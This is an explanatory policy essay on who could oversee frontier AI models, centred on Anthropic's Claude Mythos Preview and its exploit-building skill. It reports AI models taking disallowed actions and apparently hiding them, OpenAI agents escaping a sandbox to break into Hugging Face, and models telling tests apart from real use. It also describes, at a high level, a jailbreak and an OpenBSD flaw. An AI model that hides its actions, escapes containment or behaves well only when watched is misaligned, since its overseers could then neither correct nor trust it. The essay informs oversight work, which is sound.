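# Who could oversee dangerous frontier AI models

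## Claude Mythos and the question of who is in charge

Anthropic, a company in San Francisco, announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public. The model was much better than earlier ones at finding weaknesses in software and turning them into working attacks. A week later Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said on television that no governance framework existed for such things. Her remark raised the question of which public body, if any, can examine a model like this before its maker releases it, and stop the release if it is too dangerous.

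Mythos Preview is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The developer, the company that trains such a model, normally decides when to release it and to whom. Unlike the makers of most dangerous products, developers of general-purpose models do not fully choose what their products can do. Anthropic did not set out to build a hacking tool. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), attributes the model's attacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer may therefore learn what a model can do only by testing it after it is made.

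### Flaws, patches and exploits

Almost every large program contains mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a machine, read private data or take the machine over. Once the software's maintainers learn of a vulnerability, they can write a correction, called a patch, for users to install. A zero-day vulnerability is one the maintainers don't know about, so they have had zero days to fix it and no patch exists.

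The research group Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw in a program from exploit development, which means building something that uses the flaw to make the program do what the attacker wants. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender who only wants to repair the flaw can often stop after finding it.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD that shows how obscure these flaws can be. OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and people use it to run firewalls. When a computer receives data, it tells the sender which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of each stretch was plausible but didn't check the start. This was harmless by itself, but a start value about two billion places away from the real data overflowed the arithmetic, and the program then treated a single number as both below one limit and above another, which should be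 impossible. As a result, it deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it this way.

Carlini and colleagues used a simple method. They put a program and its source code in a sealed-off environment and gave the model a paragraph essentially asking it to find a security flaw. A thousand such runs, which cost under $20,000 in total, turned up the OpenBSD bug and several dozen other findings.

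Anthropic worried more about exploits. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for a flaw that would let them run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit in the morning. Until then, the shortage of skilled people had somewhat limited the number of serious attacks anyone could mount. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later named the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons Anthropic did not make it generally available.

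A list of unknown flaws in a web browser is also what the browser's maker needs to fix it. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, called the model "a double-edged sword" in a speech on 21 April, according to Reuters' *Europe must prevent misuse of Anthropic’s Mythos, Bundesbank chief warns* (2026). Whether attackers or defenders benefit first depends largely on speed, and the model could find flaws much faster than people could repair them. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, since Anthropic had human experts check the most serious reports before sending them on, to avoid overloading maintainers.

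Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead eventually. They point to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input to see what breaks it. Security people once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but now rely on them to protect important software. In the short term, though, they think attackers could have the advantage if developers release their models carelessly.

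### April 2026

Anthropic first let its staff use an early version of the model widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It had not held such a review for any earlier model. Over the following weeks, its researchers used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

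On 7 April Anthropic published these results and announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, attributes the decision largely to the model's cyber skills. Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, had not required this decision.

Instead, Anthropic gave the model to chosen organisations so that they could repair their software first, an arrangement called restricted access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million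 to groups that secure open-source software, the freely available code that much of the internet runs on. It was also talking to US officials about what the model could do.

Rob Thomas, a senior vice president at IBM, criticised the arrangement, arguing that scrutiny improves security more often than concealment does, according to The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic’s Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026). Others minded being left out. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reports that several large American banks confirmed they were trying the model, while executives at a big bank and a financial infrastructure group in Europe had not yet had the chance. A private company had in effect decided which banks could look for holes in their defences first. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a similar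 arrangement the same month, offering a model with extra cyber skills to a limited number of vetted security firms, organisations and researchers.

Finance ministers and central bankers were by then in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Most had expected to discuss war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt. But the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just called in the heads of large American banks to warn them about the model, and news of that meeting made officials from other countries nervous.

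On Tuesday 14 April Lagarde gave an interview to Bloomberg Television. Metals Mine, a news site for traders, billed it as a conversation about the Iran war, energy prices and monetary policy, so AI was hardly the main topic. She offered Anthropic as an example of "a responsible company", and said of its model that "if it falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad". She said everybody was "keen to have a framework within which to operate". The interview became known for her remark, "I don't think there is a governance framework that is there to actually mind ..." She added, "We need to work on that."

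In those remarks, Lagarde did not name a body to provide this oversight, nor did she claim the job for central banks. The next day, finance chiefs from the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large rich democracies, discussed whether AI needed its own international framework, though The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026) described the way forward as unclear. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that rules that come too early may miss their target or distort the technology, but that if they come too late "things can get out of control".

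In a speech in Venice in June, Lagarde called for global AI governance along the lines of the Cold War agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to The Next Web's *ECB’s Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026).

### Rules, supervision, testing and licensing

"Governance framework" can cover several kinds of work, and a country may well have one without the others.

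Making rules means setting out in advance what all developers must do. A parliament might require every developer to report serious accidents within a fixed number of days, for example, without ever looking at a particular model. Supervision is closer and more continuous. As they already do with banks, officials watch a particular firm, read its confidential documents, question its managers and can demand changes before anything has gone wrong.

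Testing examines the model itself. Someone gives it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and records how far it gets. This is called pre-release testing when someone other than the developer does it before the model is widely available. Anthropic had outside groups, including government organisations, test Mythos Preview and took their results into account. Tests produce evidence, but the people who run them may have no say in what happens next.

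Licensing does give officials a say, because a licensing law forbids an activity until an authority permits it. The authority can refuse, attach conditions or revoke the licence later. Such licences are common in finance. ASIC, Australia's markets regulator, responded to Mythos on 20 April by telling the firms that hold its licences, which cover selling financial services, to "be on the front foot" in protecting their customers. A licence for frontier models would require a developer to get permission before developing a model or before releasing it.

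The term "oversight" covers all of this, as well as enforcement. Its strongest form is the power to stop, meaning the legal authority to prevent a model's release or end its availability. A licensing authority has that power by design, but a government could also hold it without a licensing system, for instance through an emergency law.

### What financial authorities do

A central bank sets interest rates to keep prices stable, issues money and lends to banks in a crisis. A financial regulator sets or enforces rules for banks, insurers or markets. Some institutions are both. The ECB, for example, sets interest rates for the euro area and supervises its largest banks. A finance ministry, such as the US Treasury, is part of the government in power. It manages taxes and public spending, prepares financial laws and represents the country at meetings like the one in Washington.

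All of them took an interest in Mythos because of systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads and stops the financial system from working. Banks run decades-old programs alongside modern ones, and many rent computing from the same few cloud companies, so a successful attack on one supplier could reach many banks at once. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told fellow central bankers in June that it was "on us" to keep the next technological surprise from becoming a test of financial stability (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*).

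Ministries other than finance are also involved. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic about the model in the same week that the finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, was in Washington calling the model a "test case" for how governments handle new technology (Lord, 2026).

### Dangers outside finance

Officials and developers also worry about biological misuse, where a model helps somebody make a weapon from a virus or other agent. Anthropic tests for two levels of this risk. The lower level is significant help to people with basic scientific training in making known biological or chemical weapons. The company found it hard to be sure whether Mythos Preview had reached this level, and added filters that block dangerous answers. The higher level is help to expert teams in creating new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic judged that the model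 had not reached this level. In one of its trials, biology PhD graduates used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan they produced had critical shortcomings.

Another danger is loss of control over AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools as a person would. An agent might pursue its task in ways that its users have forbidden and could not easily undo. In the system card, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview acting against its makers' intentions as very low, but higher than for earlier models. On rare occasions, the company had seen its models take clearly disallowed actions and, even more rarely, apparently try to hide them. It also called it "alarming" that the world seemed to be heading quickly towards superhuman systems without stronger safety arrangements across the industry.

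### Since April

Models' cyber capabilities have improved considerably. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out the model having a "Critical" level of cyber skill. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports a 39% success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

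In April, Claude Mythos Preview took over a small practice network with no active defenders in three out of ten attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that by December GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, was succeeding in all 12 runs against a hardened network.

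Meanwhile, on 6 October, Anthropic opened an expanded three-tier programme through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks on cyber work.

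## Is there a gap in oversight?

Lagarde was not alone in thinking that nobody was in charge. Later in April, *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published on the law and policy website Just Security, made the same complaint at length. It argued that no regulator had the authority to make Anthropic hold the model back, and that no government could have stopped the company from releasing it. It described the public as "relieved—rather than protected". *After Mythos*, from the US advocacy group ARI, called Anthropic's restraint "responsible, yet ultimately voluntary" and found little that would reliably make the next developer do the same. Anthropic's own account supports the view that its restraint was voluntary, since even its voluntary rulebook had not required the decision.

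Critics who see a gap in oversight make four separate complaints. They say that no public body has the legal power to stop a release, that nobody outside the company knows enough about the model, that officials lack the skill to judge it, and that national powers don't reach foreign developers or models that anyone can download. Some of these complaints could be true even if others are false.

### Who could have stopped a release?

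No US federal law would have required Anthropic to ask permission if it had decided in April to sell Mythos Preview to the public. President Biden's 2023 executive order had made companies report their largest training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but the Trump administration had rescinded it. California's law on frontier models, which was in force, requires developers to assess and disclose catastrophic risks but does not forbid them to release a risky model. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, calls "hardly a major disincentive".

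The European Union came closer. Anthropic had signed a code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and signatories may put a model on the European market only if its risks are acceptable. But the developer decides whether they are, and as Just Security points out, neither the Act nor the code specifies how far a company must reduce them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, could only talk to developers informally until 2 August.

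So in April the complaint looked right. Then, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on Mythos and on Fable 5, the version Anthropic had just released to the public. The restrictions covered only non-Americans. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to withdraw the models everywhere, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, an essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

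Congress had not passed a frontier AI law in the meantime. Instead, the US government applied to a model the same kind of export control it was already using to keep advanced chips from China. In hindsight, the claim that no government could have stopped Anthropic looks too strong, because American officials probably had this blunt tool in April and either hadn't thought of using it this way or hadn't wanted to. By mid-June the US had both the power and the willingness to stop a frontier model, as Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) put it. Since August the AI Office has also been able to restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn, although the European Commission describes talks with developers as its "first tool of choice".

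People have paid less attention to the opposite power, that of making a company release or share a model. Nobody could have made Anthropic release Mythos Preview in April, or share it with a particular bank or hospital that wanted to check its own systems, and that still seems to be true. The AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but that doesn't help a hospital with unpatched computers. What pressure there was from the US government was against wider access. In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving the model to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

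### Who had to be told?

Anthropic briefed the American and British governments around the time of the announcement, as Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model. Other governments learned much less. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. Only Germany's said it had opened talks with Anthropic, and that agency still couldn't test the model.

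In May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that her staff had talked with Anthropic but still had no access. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to a new model (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). What European officials could learn about dangerous models thus depended on which companies chose to cooperate. By the end of May, Anthropic had decided to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) called ENISA the first EU agency to get the model.

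Europeans had so little right to information partly because Anthropic was cautious. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because the company hadn't put the model on the market. If it had, binding duties would have applied. According to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026), a Commission spokesman said the code obliged Anthropic to assess and reduce risks even from a service it might not offer in Europe. But this duty doesn't entitle officials to examine the model. As a result, a developer that holds back a model because it is dangerous may owe regulators less than one that sells it.

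California comes closer to compulsory reporting. The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a quarterly report could easily have arrived too late to warn anyone. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, counting a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That wording would seem to exclude an attack in which a criminal steers a model step by step through a bank's network.

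Even the developer has incomplete information. Anthropic wrote that, late in its testing of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. The model had also reached the maximum score on many of the objectively scored tests, so the company had to rely more on trends and its staff's impressions. Officials who receive only a summary cannot check such judgements.

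The complaint about information still largely holds. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let the AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested the earlier model in April. The AI Office can now demand documents and access, but only from companies subject to EU law.

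Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, doubts that the weeks before a release are the best time to assess a model. She told Axios that companies would press for quick answers, and that a model can be misused inside the company or leak before it is released. She wants assessors to examine the most capable models within each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. A group of unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement, which lends some support to her concern.

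### Do officials have the skill?

The general claim that there is a gap in oversight is the weakest of the four. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public money, and it can pay more than the usual government rates. By April it had tested at least 16 models. It also measured Mythos Preview's lead over other models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model completed 16.

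The complaint has more merit when applied to the EU's AI Office. It had over 125 staff in April, but it had struggled to recruit because pay was rigid and hiring took months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The unit that deals with the riskiest models is small. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

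In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps power companies, water utilities and other essential services defend against hackers. It lost about a third of its workforce between the beginning of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The agency had not replaced its chief AI officer, and it did not get Mythos at first, though other agencies did. It has since made plans to hire more than 300 people.

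American officials have also disagreed about who should lead. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the Treasury knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response to AI.

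The main problem is that skill and power belong to different institutions. Britain has capable testers, but a company can turn them away. The EU has strong powers but few people to use them. The US government acted in June because someone had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Judging how serious a jailbreak is and what it lets an attacker do takes technical knowledge, but Ball thinks White House officials made that judgment with little time or technical background and with a grudge against the company.

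### Borders and downloads

National laws can reach companies abroad. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based. A company that wants European customers has to take them seriously. The powers do less about a model that its developer never offers in Europe. CMS says it is unclear whether the AI Act would cover a model that was blocked in the EU but used to hack computers there.

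The June restrictions showed how uneven oversight powers are. One order from Washington cut off access to two models for users in every country, and no other government could have done that to an American company. For most of the ministers who met in Washington in April, part of the gap was that another government held the relevant power.

Published models are harder to oversee. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025. People can then copy the weights and run the model on their own machines, and ordering the developer to withdraw it has no effect on those copies. In April, some people feared that downloadable models would match Mythos Preview's hacking skills within six months. A diplomat wrote in UN Today that equivalents of the most capable models could be widely available in less than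 a year.

A government can stop this only before publication, and only if the developer is within its reach. Just Security therefore suggests controlling the advanced chips needed for training, which only a few companies make. But the article also cites Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who thinks such controls only delay the technology's eventual spread. This part of the gap remains as it was in April, and new powers over Anthropic or OpenAI do not narrow it.

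### Is existing law enough?

One reply is that the law already deals with what people do with these models. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, whatever tool is used, and victims may be able to sue a developer whose carelessness helped cause the damage. Other laws make systems harder to attack. The EU's NIS2 directive requires essential services such as energy and banking to manage their cyber risks, and its Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to build security into connected devices. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, told the European Parliament that these "basics" could already protect systems while officials studied the new models. The big advantage of such laws over controls on developers is that a well-defended power station is also protected against a model downloaded from abroad.

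These laws are much weaker against a rare disaster. Criminal law depends on catching someone, and hackers often work anonymously from countries that won't hand them over. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and if the harm is large enough, no company could pay for it. The protective laws are also late. By May only 21 of the 27 EU countries had put NIS2 into national law, according to figures that LaCasse cites, and the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't fully apply until December 2027.

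Defenders of the current arrangements can also point to laws that bind developers directly. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which lets the state enforce commitments that would otherwise be voluntary. But each developer sets its own thresholds for what counts as too dangerous, so a careless company could set loose ones and still comply with the law.

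Others worry more about bad rules than about gaps in oversight. Andrew Bailey warned in April that rules can come too early, and there are two good reasons to agree. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety paperwork that might put a small competitor out of business, so rules meant to restrain the leading developers could protect them instead. Rules could also keep useful tools from defenders. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, praised OpenAI for making GPT-5.5 widely available and said that it "may be the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use". If attackers will have similar models within months, each week that defenders wait for official approval shortens their head start.

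Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies. California's heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The drawback, which the legislature acknowledged, is that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too. Having no rules also may not help newcomers. In April, without rules, Anthropic chose who got the model first, and it chose mainly large, established firms.

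The worry about defenders is harder to answer. A regulator could give them early access to a model, as Anthropic did, but somebody would still have to decide who counts as a defender, and a small hospital's IT department would probably be among the last to get access.

### Should resilience come first?

A more fundamental objection is that critics are trying to control the wrong thing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, any plan that depends on keeping such models out of the wrong hands will eventually fail. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them. They consider resilience the most neglected defence today.

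Kapoor and colleagues also think that the AI industry and some of its fiercest critics both wrongly assume that AI's effects on society depend mainly on how capable the models are. This assumption leads the critics to concentrate on slowing model development. Kapoor and colleagues think that people and organisations determine how quickly AI changes society, so reforming institutions matters more.

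This argument is strong for cyberattacks because once a flaw is patched, it no longer matters which model could have found it or where that model came from. It is also the best available answer to published weights, where controls on developers fail completely.

Resilience is perhaps no longer as neglected as they suggest. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for "societal resilience", according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. But a pledge alone doesn't fix vulnerabilities. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. CISA, the agency responsible for helping those operators, lost a third of its staff.

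Resilience takes time to build, and the main difficulty with putting it first is that somebody has to provide that time. In April maintainers had barely begun to patch the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Project Glasswing, an effort to build resilience, was possible only because the company temporarily kept the model from everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. Resilience may also be harder to build against other dangers. Engineers can sometimes patch a web browser in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. The case for resilience is a good reason not to rely on controlling models, but it doesn't show that a government can do without the power to delay a model.

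### Should anyone have the power?

In the United States, lawmakers have considered stricter oversight of frontier models, so the gap is not simply something they overlooked. California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety evaluations and a way to shut models down. Critics objected that the bill relied on the computing power used in training, which they thought a poor measure of danger, and that the shutdown requirement would discourage developers from publishing models openly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In Congress, bills on frontier models stalled in committee. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on testing such models, but its section on testing stated that nothing in it authorised a mandatory licence.

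Some opponents don't want any government to have this power. According to the column in UN Today, they fear that government control could turn into a state monopoly on a tool so powerful that it "looks like an invitation to tyranny". But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in early June that governments should be able to block or reverse a release when outside assessors find unacceptable risks. Days later, the US government shut down his company's models without any such procedure.

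That episode worried even people who had never wanted a licensing system. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, complains that companies are nominally free to release their models but must in practice satisfy standards that officials devise in secret. Ball contrasts this with the US Food and Drug Administration, which must base any refusal to approve a drug on reasons listed in law, explain them in writing and allow the company to appeal. He does not want to copy that agency for AI, but he wants Congress to pass a law that constrains the government as well as the industry.

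Rinehart and Ball describe almost the opposite of the gap that Just Security described in April. The Just Security article criticized officials' inability to stop a company and proposed a new power to pause releases. By the summer, American officials had shown that they could stop a company, but Rinehart and Ball found no rules about when officials may do so.

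## What an oversight framework has to do

A working framework needs the power to stop dangerous models and rules that bind the officials who use that power. Somebody also has to decide which models the rules cover, get information about them, test them, decide on release and access, stop a model if necessary, handle incidents and repairs, and answer for all these decisions. Different institutions can do these seven jobs, as long as the results reach whoever needs them next. For example, testers have to know a model exists before they can examine it, and officials need the test results to judge whether to halt it.

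### Which models the rules cover

Lawmakers have to set a threshold, and developers or officials then measure models or companies against it. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model escapes oversight, and if it is too low, officials spend their time on harmless ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks rise gradually while a threshold is a sharp cutoff, so lawmakers have to compromise between what worries them and what they can measure.

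So far regulators have mostly measured training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's rescinded order required reports from 10²⁶. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this kind of threshold puts little burden on the industry, because only a few companies can carry out such large training runs, and only once or twice a year. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts, so officials can step in before the model exists.

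Training-compute thresholds can miss capable models because a model's abilities also depend on how much computing it uses when it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass. A model that can reason for longer or try many times might need only 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model (training it further), reusing parts of other models or expanding one. Ansari therefore treats training compute only as a useful first screen. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators also have no independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report.

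A threshold based on measured capability comes closer to what people fear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts general-purpose AI as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The US government has a narrower, classified threshold for cyber capabilities. But somebody has to test a model before any such threshold can apply, so the rules can't cover a model while the developer is still training it. A developer might also test less thoroughly for dangerous abilities if finding them brings new duties. And if the definition moves with the frontier, a model can fall outside the rules after a year without becoming any safer.

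*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the developer as a firm. (Dean Ball is the analyst who later criticised the June restrictions.) Its sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. The paper compares AI companies to banks. American law often regulates banks as firms because their products change quickly, but requires drugs to be approved one at a time. Regulating the firm would let officials look at everything risky the company does, including how it guards its technical secrets and vets its staff. Officials also would not have to decide what counts as a "new" model, which is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones.

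A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, as banking law already looks at who controls a group of companies. They are more troubled by dangerous models from firms well behind the frontier, which their spending threshold would miss, and admit they have no very good answer. Their approach works better for small, capable models from companies that spend heavily. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding. It almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in California's vetoed bill, but a spending threshold would have covered OpenAI.

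A law could combine these thresholds by putting the biggest spenders under continuous supervision and also covering any model, whoever makes it, that testing shows to pose a particular danger. This would still miss a small developer that never tests its model, but it would miss less than any single threshold. Someone also has to keep the tests current. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to give that job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a technical body within the US government.

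### Getting information, including about models nobody sells

Officials need test results, accident reports and some account of how developers use their models. Developers have most of this, so somebody must have the right to demand it. When a model has been released, officials can also follow up customer complaints, researchers' findings and news reports, but they have no such leads when a company uses a model only internally.

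*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that developers will use their most advanced systems inside their own companies first. Staff may also use them with fewer safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes access that an outside customer would never get, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request and internal systems that can change experimental code or start training runs.

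Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the American and European rules and bills they examined. First, it is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use at all; *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question under EU law. The rules are also written as if a model stays much the same between assessments, although a company may adjust an internal model continuously. Finally, one bill in Congress would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but they would already have to know which company to investigate. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by putting inspectors inside the plants.

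In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A check just before release would not prevent an accident like this during testing. After several such failures, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI called for mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate and more insight into how companies use their models internally (LawAI, 2026).

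### Testing

Testers need access to the model, and preferably to a version without its safeguards, as well as enough time and computing power to test it thoroughly. Their tests provide evidence of what one version of the model did under particular conditions. If they gave it poor tools or too few attempts, they may have underestimated what it can do.

They can also overestimate it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in March that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard automated test.

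A more worrying problem is that models can often tell when somebody is testing their behaviour. METR's *Notes* describes an experiment from November in which AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. If a model behaves well when it recognises a trap, officials learn little from the result about how it will behave at a bank. They would also need other evidence, such as records of the model's real work inside the company.

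### Deciding on release and access

Whoever decides on release has to turn this evidence into a decision. Besides approving or refusing release, they can limit who gets the model, what they may do with it and for how long. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that current thresholds specify what developers must do as models improve, but hardly address who may use those models.

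One tool for such decisions is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation uses them too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how they could work for AI. The developer writes the case, an independent reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a company board or a regulator decides. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so the developer has to show otherwise.

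A safety case has four parts. The scope covers the model, its safeguards and its users. The objective is the level of safety required. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, the model must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The arguments are the reasons to think the model meets that objective, and the evidence supports each step.

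The main argument in the sketch is that the model cannot cause such a disaster. Experts choose the abilities it would need, and tests show that it lacks them, with a margin for a year's improvement in the tools around it. After that year, the developer must write a new case.

Anthropic could hardly have used this argument for the cyber skills of Mythos Preview. It could have argued that only vetted organisations would have the model, but for a public release it would have needed to show that its safeguards worked. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Requiring a safety case would therefore probably have led to the same decision in April, but Anthropic would have had to defend it to somebody else.

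Buhl and colleagues support safety cases but write that there is little empirical evidence that they work, and that nobody yet knows how to show reliably that much more dangerous systems are safe. A figure like one in ten million may also look more scientific than it is, since no current test could measure it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers start writing safety cases too late. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because of careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument. If a developer writes the safety case after training, when it already wants to release the model, the case can become "paper safety", a rubber stamp. They propose starting the case before development and revising it until the system is retired. This would help officials who want to know about internal use, since they would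 see the argument before anybody proposed a release.

### When the decision is permanent

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct a mistake by adding safeguards, blocking a user or withdrawing the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these options. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends more cautious thresholds before such a release. This advice has some credibility because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models, helped write it.

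Users can fine-tune a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken them by accident. A safety case for publishing weights therefore has to show that the model would be safe enough without safeguards, whoever uses it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more permissive approach, in which a release is judged by how much risk it adds to what existing models already pose. This is sensible when people can easily download an equally dangerous model, because withholding another one achieves little. But the total risk could grow large over a series of releases that each add only a little.

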